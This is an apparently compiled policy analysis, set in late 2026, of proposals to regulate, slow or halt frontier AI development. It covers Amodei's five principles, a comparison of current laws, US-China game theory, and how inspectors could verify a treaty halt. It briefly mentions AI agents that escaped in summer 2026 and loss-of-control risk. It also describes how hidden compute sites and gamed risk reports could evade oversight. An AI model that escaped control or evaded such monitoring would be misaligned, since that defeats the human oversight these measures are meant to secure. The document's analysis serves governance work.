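Capable models can also do some of the safety research. Fist and Khan describe a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety, with five to seven days each. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. Two people and one problem make a small sample, and this kind of comparison works only for problems with a measurable score. If the result holds more widely, safety researchers would get much more done in a year with frontier models than in a year without them. The same ability speeds up research that makes models more powerful, so the benefit to safety depends on how companies divide the models' work between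 the two.

Amodei's new position is close to that of people who want a pause, except that he would let companies keep training more capable models, more slowly and under supervision.

### What if only the careful developers stop?

Amodei argues that a company at the frontier can improve its rivals' behaviour. He calls this a race to the top, and his best example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few of these messages, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead makes the whole field move faster.

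There is some evidence that one company's caution encourages others. After Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise. But competition also pushes companies to be less careful. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals didn't. A careful company's example probably helps much more with practices that require little sacrifice than with ones that could make a company lose its lead.

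The danger of leaving the frontier to others, including authoritarian states, is an argument against a halt only if some developers don't observe it. Anthropic seemed to accept this in June, when it supported a pause on the condition that several leading laboratories in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). In November Amodei called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. A pause would be feasible if every country joined, but he might still think it undesirable because it would delay AI's benefits. Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone.

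### Why should the rules be binding?

Companies can revise their own promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for its fourth level of risk before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without having fully defined the fourth-level safeguards, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024. That is a reasonable defence of its consistency, but it also means that the company could withdraw the promise before having to keep it.

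The Common Dreams article on public offerings explains why lawsuits, which some people would rely on instead of new rules, don't work for catastrophes. Companies that must pay for the harm they do have a reason to prevent it, but shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and every system of compensation assumes that someone can pay afterwards. An AI company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for a tenth at most, so it would have too little reason to guard against the accident. If the catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no trial. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and he wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to remain liable even if they followed the rules.

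### From disclosure rules to a speed limit

Amodei has asked for stricter rules as models have improved. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough to write good safety rules. He cites two standard worries about regulation: regulators lack the information to make complicated economic decisions (Friedrich Hayek's worry), and people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily (the Collingridge dilemma). So at the time Anthropic supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents.

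By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computation threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and might then need harsher rules.

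An aircraft endangers the public only when it flies, so a regulator can wait until the manufacturer wants to sell it. But a model that can do AI research may be dangerous while it is still inside the company. Amodei's autumn essays are mostly about this problem.

The first has a three-step plan. Each frontier company would start by admitting embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has agreed to do. These evaluators would report incidents, examine how the company trains its models, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments, including any later agreement to slow down. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their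 products. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

The November essay turns this into five principles for a law on companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a frontier model when they began to train it and when they began to use it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
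2. **Testing and audits.** A government body or licensed outsiders would test models. Under a defined procedure, the authorities could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, using it internally or continuing to train it.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to admit them by law.
4. **A waiting period.** A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.
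5. **Safety standards that rise with ability.** The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of ability without matching safety and security.

Amodei wants a federal law of this kind to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas.

Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles voluntarily. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security research can continue. The company calls this wait experimental. It has also delayed pretraining its next model until January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. Amodei writes that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic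 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic gives something up by taking these measures, and it can end any of them at any time.

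### What binds developers in December 2026?

The strongest binding law on frontier models is the EU's AI Act. It has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold at which Sanders and Casar's pause would begin. Under the EU law, a developer may continue past that threshold, but it must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

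The Act largely exempts research and development before a company puts a model on the market, so it does little about a model that a company keeps to itself and uses to build the next one. Its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, address a different problem, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not let California block a model, and the largest penalty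 is $1 million per violation. That is a millionth of the value of Anthropic, which Charlie Bullock of LawAI calls a trillion-dollar company. Amodei says Anthropic also supported disclosure laws in New York and Illinois.

No US federal statute requires safety tests for frontier models. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release to trusted partners (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*).

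The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which covers models during training as well as deployment. The signatories agree that it may make sense to turn their promises into law "over time".

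Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have applied to companies that offer such services to the Chinese public, though the country has no single AI law. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and all providers must keep illegal content out of their output. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated material. The authorities can suspend a service. These rules are much stricter than America's on chatbot output, but they exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public.

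| Rule | Binding? | Covers models used only inside the company? | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Barely | Yes, it can remove it from the European market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Partly, through reports to the state | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | Yes, as a promise | No |
| China's generative AI measures | Yes | No | Yes, it can suspend the service |
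| Amodei's five principles | Only a proposal | Yes | Yes, including during training |

Developers are therefore bound by little more than reporting duties and their own promises when it comes to the danger that worries Amodei most, an AI that speeds up AI research before it is released.

### Would companies write the rules for their own benefit?

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would make its rivals adopt practices it already has. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

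Karpf's most specific criticism is of embedded evaluators. Supervisors work inside banks because governments put them there and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator whom a company invites is more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators on a fifth of that salary, with the same skills and a desk in the same office, would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earned as much as the employees, the money would have to come from people with a stake in the company.

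METR's recent study at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is a useful test because Amodei named METR as his example of an evaluator. METR's staff found that progress had roughly doubled in speed (anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible). They had not expected this, and they could not have learned it without inside access. Ajeya Cotra of METR said publicly that Anthropic appeared to have already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to say. But Anthropic redacted some key findings, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which outsiders would need to judge how long it will last.

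Amodei's November essay addresses part of Karpf's objection, since he now asks for a law requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators. The question of who pays the evaluators remains, but a legislature could resolve it by charging developers a fee and having a public agency choose and pay them. Britain's factory inspectors also worked for the state rather than the mill owners.

The charge of self-interest also comes from within the industry. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who says that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's law would apply only at or near the frontier, so a company like Argil would have no new duties. A challenger would have them once it caught up, but by then its legal expenses would be minor compared with its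 spending on chips. Le Pogam's other point is harder to answer. Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy, but Le Pogam finds nothing on how to make the regulator trustworthy. Amodei did propose some limits on the regulator in his June essay. The government could block a model only because of the four listed risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for the charge than its essays, because the industry draft that Bullock criticised is much weaker than Amodei's five principles. Amodei says that getting as much of the five principles passed as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, and proposes testing this by writing the bill that the essay describes and asking the company to say publicly whether it supports the bill. The new Congress could do this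 in 2027.

### Are the measures too weak?

Casar answered Amodei's November essay within hours. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote, and called again for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Sanders said that people racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from where it is today, Common Dreams reports.

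This seems to be right for the waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, add the rule to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would make it 2.2 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, researchers with the old model do 120 days' worth of unaided work instead of 132, and they make up the difference in less than six days once they can use the new model. These delays presumably add up because the wait applies to each generation.

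Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and 126 days is about a third of a year. The estimate comes from a single model, and the total could be larger if progress were slower and took more generations. But the main value of the wait is that it gives people two or three months to examine a model before it helps to build its successor. The regulator could extend the wait if they found something alarming. Companies could weaken it by using the exemption for safety research, because much of this research has commercial uses. For example, safety researchers helped to develop training on human ratings so that models would do what people want, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

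Mowshowitz's main worry is enforcement. The large companies already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He cannot see how to specify a risk report that a company such as xAI or Meta would find hard to game. Even Anthropic, he says, wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it treats as its real one. He also reports that embedded evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, because even a company that means well has trade secrets to protect.

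Under Amodei's second and fifth principles, a regulator could stop a company from training a model. The strength of this power would depend mostly on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, a company can continue whenever the tests are inconclusive, which would be often with today's tests. That rule would satisfy neither Casar nor Mowshowitz. If the company must prove that its model is safe, inconclusive tests stop the work. This could amount to a halt until the science improved, which is close to what the signatories of the 2025 Statement want. Amodei's fifth principle looks more like this second rule, because a company would need to have its safety measures in place before it continued.

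### Is the law too slow?

Amodei himself raises the objection that regulation moves too slowly. In his June essay he compares AI policy to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the Commission could not enforce those rules until more than five years after the first draft.

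Congress has not been any faster. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require audits of large developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill from July would make developers keep a way to shut down their systems. WLRN reports that when the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown in September, the House had one week left before its election break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

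A legislature can partly solve this problem by setting goals and letting an agency decide details, such as the length of the waiting period, that it can change quickly. The legislature would still have to pass the first law, but a halt would need a law too. Safety tests that go out of date may miss the dangers of new models and let them through, while an outdated ban may forbid models that researchers have since learned to make safe. Someone who thinks a mistake could be permanent would prefer the outdated ban, but someone who cares about the benefits and thinks most failures will be repairable would prefer the outdated tests.

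### Do such rules go too far?

The Trump administration thinks even Amodei's kind of regulation is too much. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the administration's terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* makes a more careful version of the case, in response to a regulatory outline that Senator Maria Cantwell published in October. It objects to top-down safety standards that companies must meet before they can develop frontier systems. It prefers standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that usually writes voluntary guidance with industry and revises it continually. Companies are usually eager to adopt this guidance, so it can work almost like regulation without entrenching bad rules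 in law.

Voluntary standards work well when a bad product hurts the company's own customers, because they can go elsewhere. But if a company lost control of a model, most of the victims would never have bought anything from it. A company that spent six months on safety would bear the whole cost, while its rivals and the public would get most of the benefit. This is a standard reason for regulating pollution, and it does not depend on believing that AI could end the world.

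The government can intervene in AI development even without a law regulating it. Albergotti reports that on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive to restrict its most powerful models to US nationals, which excluded many of its own employees. The government said it had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a model released that week. Anthropic replied that the flaw was not serious enough to justify such a drastic step. Albergotti could not tell whether the directive was a new policy or retribution for the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic has since released a later version, Fable 5.2, to the public. Under the law Amodei proposes, officials could still have stopped the model, but only by following a published procedure and showing that it posed one of the risks listed in the law.

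## Could a halt be agreed and enforced?

A global halt to AI development would require rival governments, above all the United States and China, to agree to it and keep their word. A simple model of the choice these two governments face shows what an agreement would depend on.

### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries can each either stop developing more advanced AI or continue. Leaving the danger aside for now, each country gets 4 points if both stop and 3 if both continue, since a race is expensive. If only one continues, it takes the lead and gets 6 points, and the other gets 1.

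The scores can also include the danger of a disaster, which would take 100 points from both countries, whoever caused it. A disaster can happen only if at least one of them continues. If both governments put the chance at 1%, each expects to lose one point unless both stop. The American score comes first in each cell.

| 1% chance of disaster | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| US stops | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
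| US continues | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States scores higher by continuing, whatever China does. It gets 5 points instead of 4 if China stops, and 2 instead of 0 if China continues. The same is true for China. So both continue and get 2 points each, although they would have got 4 each if both had stopped. As in any prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced promise to stop would fail because each side gains by breaking it.

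Suppose instead that both governments put the chance of disaster at 3%.

| 3% chance of disaster | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| US stops | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| US continues | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

The United States now prefers to stop if China stops (4 instead of 3). If China continues, the United States still prefers to continue (0 instead of −2), because stopping alone would leave it behind and exposed to the same disaster. This is an assurance game, in which both countries will stop once each trusts the other to. If the United States thinks China will stop with probability q, stopping is worth 4q − 2(1 − q) and continuing is worth 3q, so stopping is better when q is more than two-thirds.

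The points are invented, but the model connects arguments about risk with arguments about inspection. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the estimated risk passes 2%. Inspectors supply the trust both sides need above that level, and they can still deter cheating below it. Suppose a country that discovers a cheat resumes its own work in time to bring both scores to 2. If inspectors discover cheats with probability d, cheating earns 5 − 3d points on average, which is less than the 4 points for honesty when d is more than a third. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they miss almost two-thirds of violations, but they have to find the others before the cheat's lead becomes decisive.

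Real governments estimate the risk differently. The first table would describe the choice facing Trump, who calls the danger a hoax. A Chinese government that was more afraid than he is would still have no reason to stop alone.

Developers outside the United States and China also matter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. British mill owners made a similar complaint about foreign competition. In 1906 several countries dealt with this problem for one product by signing a treaty banning white phosphorus in matches.

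### Why a pause is hard to check

Anthropic's support for a pause depends on proof that rivals have stopped too, which fits the assurance game. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark explained this position in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in June 2026.

They doubt that anyone could provide such proof yet. A company can hide a training run far more easily than an army can hide a missile silo, and the equipment used for training has many innocent uses. The temptation to cheat is strong, because whoever continued in secret could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The inspections and trust behind earlier arms-control treaties took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark think AI leaves much less time.

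Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before it called for a pause. A company gives up nothing by offering a pause that nobody can yet verify. But researchers who want a halt also worry about hidden training runs, and they have examined the problem in much more detail.

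### How would inspectors check a halt?

Scher and colleagues at Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a full draft treaty. A council would govern it, with the United States and China as its first members, each with a veto. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit. Developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for training that used between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. The halt could last for decades.

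Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that new chips can be tracked because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies produce the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre.

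Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Owners would then have to register their data centres and admit inspectors. Under the draft treaty, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as usable now, but inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a less intrusive option, inspection by video. It proposes trying such methods first on chips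 that American companies export, since the US government already wants to know where those go.

Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is doing. They could read the training code, measure how much power the chips draw, and rerun part of a declared job to check the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a further check, in which a device on the cable connecting a data centre to the outside world would reduce all traffic to short mathematical fingerprints and record the time of each. Any change in the data would change the fingerprint, so the owner could not later invent an innocent explanation for the traffic. The owner would have to show that the declared jobs matched the record, and inspectors who still had doubts could cut the power.

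Inspectors would also rely on information from people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible checks, starting with protection for whistleblowers. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum for informants and their families, and large rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, giving them 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them. These methods will become less useful as AI does more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people who might talk.

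### What would the checks miss?

Small sites are hard to find. The table below shows what an observer could see at each site, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long the site would need to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. The times assume that each chip, or H100 equivalent, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach the limit | What an observer could see |
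|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 3 days | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building; satellites usually find it |
| 1,000 | About a month | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | About 10 months | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | About 5 years | Nothing; the treaty would allow a cluster of this size without monitoring |

These detection figures apply to owners who aren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined government could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

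A secret project that broke the treaty's limit would not necessarily take the lead, however. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about ten months to match a training run of 10^26 operations, the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Investigators could use that time to follow up a tip or an unexplained electricity bill. In the early years of a halt, they would probably have a reasonable chance of finding a project large enough to matter.

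Better algorithms would erode this advantage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years, developers would need only 1/81 as much computation, and the ten months would shrink to less than four days. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as training, for the reason Yudkowsky and Soares give. But Scher reports that researchers developed about half the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster that small. Researchers often need many more chips to learn whether an idea works at full scale, so inspectors would have a better chance of catching them at that stage.

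Openly released models are another gap in enforcement. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that make it work, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. The draft treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, but someone with 16 chips could exceed that limit after about six months without being inspected. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. Poorer countries would benefit from cheap access, but a later halt would be harder to enforce if more capable models were already in circulation.

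Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before AI could do much of AI research. After that, inspectors would have to monitor how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which is much more intrusive. The draft is a year old, and that point may already have passed, given how much of Anthropic's research Claude now leads.

### Where do governments stand?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government supports a halt, and both rejected even the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September. Amodei had written that the world would need China's cooperation, but that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as KPBS reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's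 AI development* (2026). Trump called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Each government saw the proposal as a way for the other to win, as players in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to.

According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the United States and China had held no official dialogue on AI since May 2024. At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi established one, along with a hotline for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

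In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). On the same visit, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

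A hotline could keep one country from mistaking another's accident for an attack, but it would not limit AI training. Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building, and add limits only later. The talks could therefore be an early step towards a treaty, though neither leader has described them that way. Xi has said that AI must remain under human control and has called for a global framework to govern it, but a government can support both while its companies train larger models.

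During the UN General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Neither the United States nor China joined the declaration, according to UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed these calls in *Statement* but asked every country to halt the most dangerous work, in particular recursive self-improvement.

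Britain hopes to find wording that both will accept. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. It is closer to Amodei's programme than to the draft treaty, because nothing in it would stop a company from training a more capable model. But the independent checks would give governments some of the experience and access they would need to enforce a halt later.

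### Have governments held back a technology before?

Supporters of a treaty most often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which countries can make only in specialised plants, and inspectors can measure how much material goes in and out. Inspectors can also tell most civilian work from military work, because reactor fuel is usually not enriched enough for a bomb. By contrast, the same AI chip can be used both to serve a hospital and to train a forbidden model.

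Even bitter rivals have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But both already had enough weapons to deter an attack, so giving up some of them did not mean losing the arms race. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has tolerated these failures, but Scher and colleagues argue that it could not tolerate a single failure to prevent superintelligence.

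The Biological Weapons Convention is a worse precedent for supporters of a halt. It came into force in 1975 without any inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, which supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers. Small AI research projects would be about as easy to disguise as those laboratories, though a large training run would not.

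Human cloning was much easier to restrain. After scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned cloning to produce a baby, and nobody is known to have done it. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, but that was probably enough because there was so little to gain from cloning. Most cloned embryos failed, the public was horrified, and a country with cloned babies would not have been richer or safer. In the race model, continuing alone would have brought almost no extra benefit.

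States want AI for military power, as they do nuclear weapons, but AI also has much greater commercial value. The concentrated chip industry is a considerable advantage for inspectors, and their main one.

### Would the public support a halt?

Polls have found majorities for pausing or restricting AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. When YouGov told Americans in April 2023 that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 69% said yes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worded its question differently that spring and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

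Pollsters later asked about stronger measures than a six-month pause. The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll combines Americans who thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable with those who thought nobody should ever develop it. The first answer is easy to give, since few people would want an unsafe system. In January 2025, YouGov asked people in Britain a blunter question for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and 60% favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans.

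In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. They preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. This shows strong support for regulation, even with some loss of speed, but Gallup did not offer a halt as an option.

These polls all predate the escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026, which may have increased support. None included a question about whether people would want their own country to stop while a rival continued. In the race model, a country gets its worst score by stopping alone, so people who support a joint halt might stop supporting it if they learned that the other side was cheating.

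## What would a delay cost, and how much risk must it remove to be worth it?

Even a halt that every country observed would postpone whatever good the next generations of AI could do, most clearly in medicine. If more capable AI would cure diseases that doctors cannot treat today, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during a delay. Whether the delay is worth those deaths depends on how much safer it makes everyone else.

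### A break-even calculation

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without the delay and p′ the chance with it. Let L be what the catastrophe would destroy, and B the benefits people lose by waiting. The delay is worth it if

(p − p′) × L > B.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a one-year delay would result in 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive. The delay would therefore save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 6 million divided by 8 billion. That is 0.075 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,300. This estimate counts only lives.

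A year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 1%, and thinks a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, should therefore want the delay, because the risk would fall by 0.1 percentage points. But even someone who puts the chance at 50% should oppose the delay if they think it would leave the risk unchanged. The reduction would be smaller if other countries continued developing AI.

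| Length of delay | Deaths AI would prevent | Who counts | Fall in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | People now alive | 0.0075 |
| One year | 10% | People now alive | 0.075 |
| One year | All | People now alive | 0.75 |
| Ten years | 10% | People now alive | 0.75 |
| One year | 10% | A trillion future people as well | 0.0006 |
| For ever | 10% | People now alive | 10 |

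At today's birth rate, about a trillion people will be born in the next 8,000 years. If their lives count, even a tiny fall in the risk justifies a year's delay.

A permanent ban is much harder to justify than a temporary delay. If AI would have prevented a tenth of the deaths of everyone now alive, the ban would lead to 800 million deaths, so it would have to remove 10 percentage points of risk to be worth it. Counting future generations doesn't lower that threshold, because a permanent ban would deprive them of AI's benefits too, and both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor. Concern for the distant future is therefore a strong reason to accept a temporary delay, but not a comparable reason for a permanent ban. If a one-year pause had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, it would have to remove an extra half a point of risk, nearly seven times what the one-year delay alone would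 require.

Two other adjustments work in opposite directions. Most people who die are old, so AI might give each person it saved only ten more years, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from everyone. In that case, the threshold for a one-year delay would fall to a quarter of its earlier value, about 0.019 points. But advanced AI might also protect humanity from other disasters, which would raise the threshold. Suppose wars and pandemics have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of ending humanity, and AI would remove this danger. A year's delay would then have to lower AI's own risk by another 0.1 points, no matter how many future people we count. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he calls any such estimate very speculative.

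### How much risk is economic growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for higher living standards. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance of extinction. Society decides how many years to use it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

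value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ annual risk.

The right side is 10. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6. Because this is less than 10, society should start using the AI. As people become richer, they have more to lose and extra income matters less to them, so the left side rises. Society should stop using the AI when the left side reaches 10.

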